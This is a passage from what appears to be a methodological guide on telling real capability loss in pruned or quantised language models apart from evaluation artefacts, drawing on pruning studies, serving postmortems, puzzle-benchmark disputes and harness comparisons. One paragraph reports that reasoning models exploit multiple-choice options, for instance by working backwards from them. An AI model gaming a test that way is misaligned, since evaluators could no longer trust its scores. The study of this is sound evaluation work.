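Neither the retrained Qwen2.5 model's answers nor the pruned Qwen3.5 model's distinguish questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". The retrained Qwen2.5 model wrote "yes" 97 times out of 100, so it got 69/70 (98.6%) of the "yes" questions right but 2/30 (6.7%) of the "no" questions, an average of 52.6%. Its strict accuracy is only 4 points below the unpruned model's because most of the correct answers are "yes". The pruned Qwen3.5 model wrote "no" 99 times, and its score of 31% looks much worse only because "no" is the rarer answer.

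Balanced accuracy can also mislead if it counts unparseable answers as wrong. Another version of Qwen2.5, with 3% pruned, wrote "yes" 78 times and gave no parseable answer to the other 22 questions. It got 53 of the 70 "yes" questions right and none of the 30 "no" questions, so its balanced accuracy was (53/70 + 0/30) / 2 = 37.9%. Das and colleagues point out that this is lower than the pruned Qwen3.5 model's, although its strict accuracy is higher. But among the 78 parseable answers, it got all 53 "yes" questions right and all 25 "no" questions wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The two models are equally poor at telling "yes" from "no", and the difference in their balanced accuracy comes from the missing answers.

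The evidence in such cases supports only the claim that the written answers have stopped depending on the question. Das and colleagues go further and describe strict accuracy as reporting comprehension "that is no longer there". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when "yes" is right and 0.7 when "no" is right. Greedy decoding writes "yes" every time, yet the probabilities perfectly separate the two kinds of question. To check for this, an evaluator can pair each question whose correct answer is "yes" with each whose correct answer is "no", and count how often the first gets the higher probability of "yes". A result near 50% means the probabilities carry no usable information either, while a result well above 50% means the model still distinguishes the questions but has acquired a bias.

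### A score at chance level

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always picks the same letter scores about 25%, just like a model that guesses. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 25.44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, after training with CoLaR, a method that replaces written reasoning with compressed internal vectors. Xie and colleagues concluded that the model's general knowledge was "gone, not merely degraded".

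They also tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They give 25% as the chance level for all three tests. The last column of the table shows how much of the original margin above chance remained after training.

| Test | Before CoLaR | After CoLaR | Margin above chance that remained |
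|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.07% | 25.44% | 2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.63% | 32.34% | 58% |
| HellaSwag | 61.64% | 50.80% | 70% |

A model with no general knowledge left should not keep more than half of its margin on science questions. The training may have removed specialised knowledge, which matters more for MMLU than for the other two tests, or it may have damaged something that only MMLU depends on.

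Xie and colleagues do not state how they scored the three tests, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Evaluators often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, but score the other two tests by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each option. If Xie and colleagues did this, only MMLU required the model to match an answer to its letter. They used a version of CoLaR trained on school mathematics problems, whose answers are numbers, so the training could have weakened the model's ability to do this.

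Their explanation for the fall fits a failure of expression at least as well as a lost ability. They suggest that compressing every reasoning step rewrites the mapping from the model's internal states to its vocabulary. A model with a damaged mapping could still hold the knowledge in those states.

The test probably worked, because the untrained model scored 46.07% on it and a model trained with Xie and colleagues' own method scored 42.26%. Two quick checks would have made the conclusion about CoLaR much safer. The first is counting how often the model chose each letter. If it chose "C" almost every time, its 25% is just the share of questions whose right answer is C. The second is scoring MMLU again using the full text of the options.

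### Run the intact model through the same pipeline

The intact and degraded models need the same questions, prompt, token limit, decoding rule and marking script, because a change in any of these can look like damage. Das and colleagues tested TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on questions about short passages and scored it by F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. TinyLlama scored 57.69 on a graphics processor (GPU) and 18.84 on a Raspberry Pi, which looks like a severe loss.

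The two runs used different instructions for how to phrase the answer. When Das and colleagues tried both instructions on one GPU with the same 100 questions, the score was 55.29 with one and 17.13 with the other. Changing the instruction alone could therefore produce a gap of 38.16 points, almost all of the 38.85-point difference between the devices.

If the intact model scores much lower than it has in other people's tests, the evaluator should repair the pipeline before testing anything else. A good score from the intact model shows that the script can read that model's answers, but the script may still misread the degraded model's. After Das and colleagues pruned 7% of Qwen3.5's channels, its answers to the passage questions grew from an average of 29 characters to 61. A script written for short phrases may misread the longer answers, so the evaluator should still read the outputs even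 when the intact model scores well.

### Run the degraded model on a second implementation

The same weights can give different answers on different machines. Computers round intermediate results, and different software adds numbers in different orders, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either one may be chosen. Such differences should be small and favour neither implementation. A large gap is a reason to suspect the software, settings or hardware before the weights.

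The unpruned 4-bit Gemma model had a strict accuracy of 53% on yes/no questions when run on a GPU and 32% on a CPU. On the GPU, 78% of its answers could be parsed, compared with 41% on the CPU. Among the answers that could be parsed, accuracy was higher on the CPU, at 78% against 68%. On the passage questions, F1 differed by one point between the GPU and the CPU. An evaluator who had seen only the CPU result might have blamed quantisation for a drop that the GPU run did not reproduce.

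Two implementations can agree on a wrong score if both use the same faulty file, such as an incorrect prompt template. A second implementation is therefore a better check when it shares as little as possible with the first.

#### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind that affected users of a commercial service. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models without altering the models' weights.

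From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a configuration error on one type of chip, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

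The third bug affected how the servers picked the next token. To find the most probable tokens, a server has to compare probabilities held on several chips. Some steps of this comparison used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests.

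This last fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that gave correct results on a CPU, which showed that the fault lay in how the specialised chips ran it. Anthropic withdrew the faulty changes and switched to an exact routine.

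User complaints led to the investigation. Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks, has engineers try them out, and releases changes to small groups first, but these measures did not pick up the decline. The company gives several reasons:

- Its evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had occurred.
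- Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause.

An average score can hide a fault like the first one. If 0.8% of the requests in a 1,000-question test go to the wrong server, the fault affects about eight questions and lowers the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The standard error for a model that scores around 80% is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Some users had a far worse experience, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve its users.

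#### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

A model can also run correctly inside a product that handles it badly. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, before the company published its explanation. Fortune (2026) later quoted a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". From outside the company, the model seemed to have lost an ability.

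Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the reported quality problems to three separate changes to Claude Code and two related products. The Decoder lists the changes as a lower setting for how much the model reasons, a caching bug and a change to the prompt. Anthropic says it had fixed all three problems by 20 April and that they did not affect its API, through which other programs call the models directly.

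*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post by the developer Willison (2026) that shares its title with Anthropic's report, singles out one change from 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later turn. The model then seemed forgetful and repetitive because the software had removed its earlier reasoning.

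InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the confusing mix of complaints to each change reaching a different share of traffic on a different schedule. Ordinary benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding the deletion bug. Tests that call the model through the API bypass the product's software, and tests that start a new session for each question never leave a session idle for an hour. To catch the bug, an evaluator would have had to pause a long session in Claude Code, resume it after an hour, and compare the replies with those from an identical session that had not been paused.

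## Repeat the test with the restriction lifted

A model can fail a correctly scored test because of a restriction such as a token limit. To check for this, the evaluator keeps the weights fixed, lifts one restriction and asks the same questions again. If the score rises, the first score underestimated what those weights can do, unless the new conditions supplied part of the answer.

| Restriction | How to lift it | What else could raise the score |
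|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Raise the token limit until almost no answer reaches it | The model lists several answers and the script accepts any of them |
| Reasoning budget | Let the model write more working before it answers | The script picks up a right answer that the model considered and rejected |
| Tools | Provide a calculator or a way to run code | The tool does the work that the test was meant to measure |
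| Context management | Keep earlier messages and reasoning instead of deleting them | The earlier messages contain answers to similar questions |
| Required format | Accept the answer in another form | The new form sets an easier task |

If the evaluator raises the token limit and adds a calculator in the same run, a higher score doesn't show which change helped. But testing each change alone can miss an improvement that needs both. Suppose a quantised model is limited to 32 tokens and told to write only the answer. Removing only the instruction leaves no room for working, and if only the limit is raised, the model still writes just the answer. Each change alone might leave the score at 40%, while both together raise it to 75%. A practical approach is to lift all the restrictions at once and, if the score rises, put them back one at a time.

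The evaluator also needs to retest the intact model with the same changes. Suppose a higher token limit raises the intact model's score from 70% to 85% and the degraded model's from 40% to 55%. The original limit lowered both scores equally, so it doesn't explain the 30-point gap between them. If the degraded model's score rises to 83% instead, the limit explains nearly all of the gap. If neither score changes, the evaluator has ruled out only that restriction as the cause of the gap.

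### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that started a long dispute about what a failed test shows. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, on four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
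- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers on a line that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the moves. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also wrote less working, although most were far below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models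 "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

### Whether the answer fits within the limit

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came from the design of the test. The comment, which Lawsen wrote largely with the help of the model Claude Opus, estimates the length of a full Tower of Hanoi solution. With N discs, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write:

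tokens ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1)

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 or more discs within the length limit, so a score of zero there is no evidence of a missing ability. The limit is a poor explanation for failures at eight discs, where a model could write the whole list of moves 25 times. The number of lists that fit matters because the prompt included an instruction to write a complete list whenever the model explored a solution in its working, and with 12 discs there was room for only one.

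Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop. When someone else repeated the test, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This answer is not a failed attempt in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and a marking script should count answers like it separately.

The position of the first mistake helps to tell the two apart. If a model only stops early, the moves it has listed are correct. In an appendix that answers their critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from the study.

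A model can fail to produce a long list of moves even if it is very good at each one. Suppose it has a 0.9973 probability of getting each move right and never corrects a mistake. It then solves 92% of puzzles with five discs (31 moves), 50% with eight discs and only 6% with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on the opening moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as more moves were requested, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

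A constant error rate is probably not the whole explanation, because it would not depend on the number of discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Random choice of tokens doesn't explain the failures either. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles with random sampling but none with greedy decoding.

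### Puzzles that have no solution

For larger River Crossing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three seats. Lawsen pointed out that puzzles with more than five pairs have no solution with such a boat, so the models were getting zero on impossible puzzles. Lifting a restriction on the model can't make such a puzzle solvable, so the evaluator has to replace it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which can take around 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

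Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs but kept their conclusion, because the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. That puzzle has a two-seat boat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two-seat puzzles easily, so not all reasoning models of the time failed at three pairs.

### Asking for a program or for fewer moves

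Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Changing the format removed the length problem, but it also changed the task. A model can write this program if it knows the general method, which is in many textbooks, and a computer then carries out the 32,767 moves. The result is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models fail even when the prompt contains the method, because a model may be able to state a procedure without being able to follow it for hundreds of steps.

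A better way to test the length explanation is to keep the task the same but shorten each answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs, even though each answer was short. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to have trouble at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking the rules.

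*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original test with up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. The researchers then gave two models a tool that makes one move, blocks illegal moves and reports the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than before, often because they got stuck in loops. Each test was run only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

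With the tool, the models no longer had to track the discs, but they had to choose each move in a separate turn and read a growing history. The experiment therefore changed more than one condition. *LEAD* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which the model has the best strategy, receives only the current position, and writes one move and the position that follows. The evaluator can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

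The dispute showed that scores on unsolvable puzzles, or on puzzles whose solutions exceed the token limit, were not evidence about the models. Several 2025 models still failed to carry out a few hundred Tower of Hanoi moves in text when the token limit left enough room. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on the claim being tested. The evidence favours the claim that the models can describe a method that works for any number of discs, but counts against the claim that they can carry out 255 moves without tools.

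Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, while GPT-5 Pro failed. This evidence is weaker than the 2025 repeats because the levels are hard to match to numbers of discs and the token budget did not grow with the difficulty. Utsho and colleagues also use "collapse" for answers that are incomplete or unparseable within the budget, and a length limit could cause either.

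### When a tool does the work

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to know whether the models could carry out the steps themselves. They compare this with a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answer. If an evaluator allows a tool and the score rises, the evaluator may credit the model with work that the tool did, which is the opposite error to mistaking a restriction for a missing ability.

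*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much of the work a tool can do. The task uses a hidden formula with many terms, each combining three of 12 variables. The model sees the first terms and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to name the three variables in the next term. A random guess is right once in 220 times. To find the answer, the model must remove the effect of every known term from the examples, so the calculation gets longer as the number of known terms grows.

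The table shows correct answers with and without the ability to run code. It counts four GPT-5.6 Sol requests that ended in server errors as failures.

| Model | Known terms | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
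| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

As a useful control, Koplow and colleagues gave the same kind of tool to small Qwen3 models, which are much weaker. Without code, the reasoning versions with 4 billion and 30 billion weights were close to guessing by the time they had 31 known terms. With code, the smaller one stayed highly accurate and the larger one became almost perfect. Since even a model with 4 billion weights can score high with code, such a score is poor evidence that a model can do the long calculation itself.

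The models still had to write a correct program, and some did so better than others. Small Qwen3 models without reasoning training improved with code, but their accuracy fell as the number of terms grew. With 127 known terms, the 30-billion-parameter reasoning model often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of corrections.

Koplow and colleagues also let a model solve a step by running code, then switched off code execution and asked for the next term. They changed nothing else, so the program and its output were still in the conversation. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. Having a working program to look at was not enough, so the gain had come from running the code.

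An evaluator can give the same tool to a much weaker model to check how much of a degraded model's score comes from the tool. Suppose a calculator raises a quantised model's score on arithmetic problems from 40% to 90%. If the weaker model scores 88% with the same calculator, the calculator probably accounts for most of the quantised model's score. If the weaker model scores 30%, the quantised model must have an ability that the weaker one lacks, such as choosing the right calculation.

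### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for finishing in fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

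The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one action to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary.

OpenAI had already found that this matters for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move from only a record of recent actions and brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about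 a sixth of the output tokens. Because both settings changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The two headline scores for Astra also come from different reasoning settings. The 62.7% is from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". A fair comparison keeps the setting the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
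| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gain is large in every row, so the difference in reasoning settings doesn't explain it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter gives Astra back its own earlier thinking and no outside information about the games, which is more like letting a student keep their rough work than giving them a calculator. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, also had its reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test but scored only 38.3%. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran that test itself on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on a partly private set. Still, better memory alone does not solve the games, and most of Astra's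 99.9% reflects what it can do when it keeps its reasoning.

Other harnesses may contribute more to a model's score. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its developers report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. If that figure holds up, a near-perfect score with that harness can't distinguish Astra from a weaker model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools", partly because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

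Which score to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Astra's 62.7% is the relevant score for that ability. The higher score is relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game at all, and to companies whose products preserve the model's reasoning. Comparisons between models need the same harness for both. News reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

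## Ask the same questions in easier formats

Choosing an answer from a list is usually easier than writing one. If a degraded model can no longer write an answer but still picks it out of four options, it may have kept part of the ability. An evaluator can ask the same questions in several formats and see whether the score recovers in the easier ones.

### The paired-item test

Wen and colleagues, who gave their pruned model the Azores question, call their version of this comparison a paired-item test:

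1. Ask the intact model each question twice, once for a written answer and once with multiple-choice scoring.
2. Keep only the questions it gets right both times.
3. Prune the model and repeat both tests on those questions.
4. Count the questions that the pruned model gets right only in multiple-choice scoring.

Step 2 removes questions whose answers the intact model could recognise but never write. Without this step, they would look like damage from pruning.

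In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B by using WANDA to set half of its weights to zero. They tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages, with 200 questions in each of nine languages. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Among the questions that the intact model had got right in both formats, the pruned model recognised the correct answer but failed to write it for 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It failed few of these questions in both formats.

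The damage might be uneven because the calibration sample was in English. Pruning again with a sample balanced across the nine languages raised both kinds of score, but the gap between them stayed close to 44 points. Other models gave similar results, with a recognition-only share across languages of 28% for Qwen3-8B, 39% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

In smaller Qwen3 models, by contrast, pruning damaged multiple-choice scores at least as much as written answers, and Wen and colleagues think these models more often lose the answer itself. They suggest that larger models store the relevant information in more places, so some of it survives, but they did not test this. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and had a higher recognition-only share.

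The intact model probably got some answers right by a narrow margin, so any small disturbance could have made them wrong. An evaluator can estimate how many by giving the intact model the same questions with a reworded instruction. If the intact model can then recognize but not produce the right answer to 5% of the questions, pruning explains only the pruned model's share of such questions above 5%.

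### Put the drops on one scale

A fall of 9 points in written answers and a fall of 3 points in multiple choice are hard to compare, because the two scores start at different levels and have different chance levels, about zero and 25%. Wen and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the accuracy that the format could lose. They define this only in words, but with the chance level as the floor it becomes:

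normalised drop = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance level)

On written answers, the pruned model's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, a normalised drop of 9.1 / 46.9 = 0.19. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a normalised drop of 3.2 / (90.0 − 25) = 0.05. The model lost about a fifth of its accuracy on written answers and about a twentieth of its above-chance accuracy on multiple choice. Wen and colleagues report similar averages of 0.21 and 0.05.

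They also tested an intermediate format, in which the prompt lists four candidate answers but the model still has to write its reply. The average normalised drop in this format was 0.10. The list helped only if it contained the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% without a list and 75.8% with the right answer and three wrong ones. It was 42.2% when the list held only the three wrong answers, and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. The 46.9% matches the intact model's score, so these figures probably come from the model before pruning.

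### What a right choice can show

A model can pick the right option by luck. Suppose pruning erases 40 of 100 answers. The model can no longer write any of those 40, but if it guesses among four options for each, it will still get about 10 right. Those 10 would count as recognised even though pruning erased them.

Guessing also produces about three wrong choices for every lucky one, so the number of questions the model fails in both formats shows how much it is guessing. Blind guessing alone can't explain Swahili's 39 recognition-only answers per 100, because pruning would have to erase 156 answers out of every 100 to produce that many.

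Educated guessing is harder to rule out. Wen and colleagues used the right answers to other questions in the same language as the wrong options. A question about when the Azores were discovered might therefore have offered a date, a person's name and the height of a mountain, and a model could choose the date just because the question begins with "When". The prompt also contained the passage about the Azores, and the right answer was probably the only option that appeared in it. With these clues, a model might pick all 40 of the erased answers.

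Wen and colleagues repeated the test with wrong options that were spelled as much like the right answer as possible. The recognition-only share hardly changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%, so the model probably wasn't relying on obvious differences in form. But the new options still came from other questions, so most were presumably still absent from the passage.

An evaluator can make the right option harder to guess by taking the wrong options from the same passage, such as other years it mentions. The evaluator can also delete the question and leave only the passage and the options. If the model still picks the right answer 80% of the time, it doesn't need the question to choose correctly, so its choices are poor evidence that it can answer the question.

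Models that reason before they choose can get even more help from the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with the options either shown before the model starts to reason or left out. Recent reasoning models were especially good at using the options, for instance by working backwards from them. An evaluator who lets a degraded model reason with the options in view may therefore credit it with an ability to solve problems when it can only eliminate wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' multiple-choice scoring did not allow written reasoning, so this problem is less likely to affect their results.

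The passage contained the answer, so the study measures answer extraction more than stored knowledge. To test whether the weights still hold a date, the evaluator has to remove the passage and start again from step 1, keeping only the questions that the intact model answers from memory. The result could well be less favourable, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu's quantised models lost many rare facts in tests of that kind.

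### How close the right answer came

If pruning has only pushed the right answer out of first place, the answer's probability should still be high. Wen and colleagues ranked the pruned model's whole vocabulary by probability and checked the position of the right answer's first token. Its median rank was 3.5 for recognition-only questions and 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed.

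A high rank for the first token is weaker evidence than it seems. The reference answer in the Azores case was "Around 1427", whose first token is presumably "Around". That token ranked third, but "Around 1500" begins with it too. Only a few tokens are likely to follow a question that asks for a date, and the right answer will often start with one of them even if the model has no information about the year. Comparing the probability of the whole answer with that of a wrong answer in the same form, such as "Around 1472", would be more informative. An evaluator could also repeat the ranking with an unrelated passage in the prompt. If the median rank is still about 4, it reflects the type of answer rather than the specific answer.

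#### Ten attempts instead of one

The model may also give the right answer if it gets several attempts. Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 900 questions and counted a question as recovered if any of the ten was right.

| Decoding | Intact model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one right answer in ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning reduced the model's right answers by a net 82 under greedy decoding but by only about 6 with ten samples. Over five repetitions, sampling recovered 31.4% of the questions the pruned model had failed, compared with 19.5% of those the intact model had failed. Beam search, which follows the five most probable partial answers at once, recovered fewer, but pruning also lowered the beam-search score by only 2.9 points. These results are the study's best evidence that pruning moved many answers down the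 model's ranking without removing them.

The sampling figures don't show that the pruned model can answer the questions, because someone who already knows the right answer has to pick it out of the ten. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the figures as an upper bound.

A stricter version marks only the most common of the ten answers, which the user can pick without knowing the right one. Sampling is more useful when the user can easily check each attempt, for example by running a program's tests. It also helps to count how often a particular wrong answer of the same type appears among the ten samples. If a particular wrong year appears as often as the right one, the model is only guessing dates.

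#### One solved example

Wen and colleagues also put one solved example in the prompt, with its own passage, question and short answer. The table shows how far the intact model leads the pruned model on written answers, alongside the recognition-only shares from the paired-item test.

| Language | Recognition-only share | Lead without example | Lead with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
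| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

In Arabic, Russian and Swahili, the example removed at least three quarters of the intact model's lead. The example came from a different question, so it could not have supplied the answers, but it may have shown the model what kind of reply the marking script accepts, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If it did, part of the original loss was due to the style of replies such as "the 15th century". A lead can also shrink because the intact model gets worse, so a report should include both scores. With the example, the intact model scored 57.0% in Swahili and the pruned model 51.5%.

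Bengali has the highest recognition-only share, but the example helped it least. Sampling recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures in Bengali, compared with 59% in Swahili. The example and sampling results suggest that much of the ability to write the answer in Bengali was gone, although the paired-item test alone would have made Bengali look like the clearest case of lost access. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way the model splits Bengali text into tokens contributes to this. If a word takes many tokens, the model has to get more steps right in a row.

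### Why written answers fail first

Pruning can severely damage a model's written answers even when its internal values change little. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed whole components from several models. Removing eight feed-forward layers from Mistral-7B lowered its average score from 69.3% to 64.3% on five multiple-choice tests and from 22.3% to 0.8% on five tests with written answers. Chance level on the multiple-choice tests averages 40%, so the model lost 17% of its above-chance score on those tests and 96% on the written ones. On NQ-Open, a written test of factual questions that evaluators normally ask without a passage, its score fell from 27.9% to 2.0%.

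The explanation starts with logits, the scores that a model gives to all tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

probability of A / probability of B = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

If token A has a probability of 0.30 and token B has 0.29, their logits differ by 0.034, so a shift of 0.05 toward B puts B first. If pruning causes that shift, the pruned model then continues a different text from the intact one. He et al. found that the two models' outputs were much more alike at the first token than later.

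They also derive an approximation for how far pruning changes the probabilities as a whole, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL divergence ≈ variance of the logit changes / (2 × temperature²)

The temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and the variance gives more weight to more probable tokens. If pruning raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the token probabilities stay the same. Pruning affects the output mainly when it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

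In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator makes only one comparison among a few options. He et al. found that the option tokens usually had low probabilities, which pruning changed less than those of more probable tokens, and the most probable of the four options often stayed the same.

This account makes a preserved multiple-choice score less reassuring. The order of the options still carries information, so the model has kept something, but the right answer may be far from the top of the full ranking. Some of the models could hardly write. When He and colleagues removed eight feed-forward layers from Qwen-2.5-7B and asked it a simple arithmetic question, it produced a string of repeated words. Saying that such a model has lost access to particular facts would be misleading. An evaluator can check whether a model can still write by asking it to copy a sentence. If it can't, its low score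 on written answers doesn't show which facts it has kept.

### Can a trained prompt show that knowledge was displaced?

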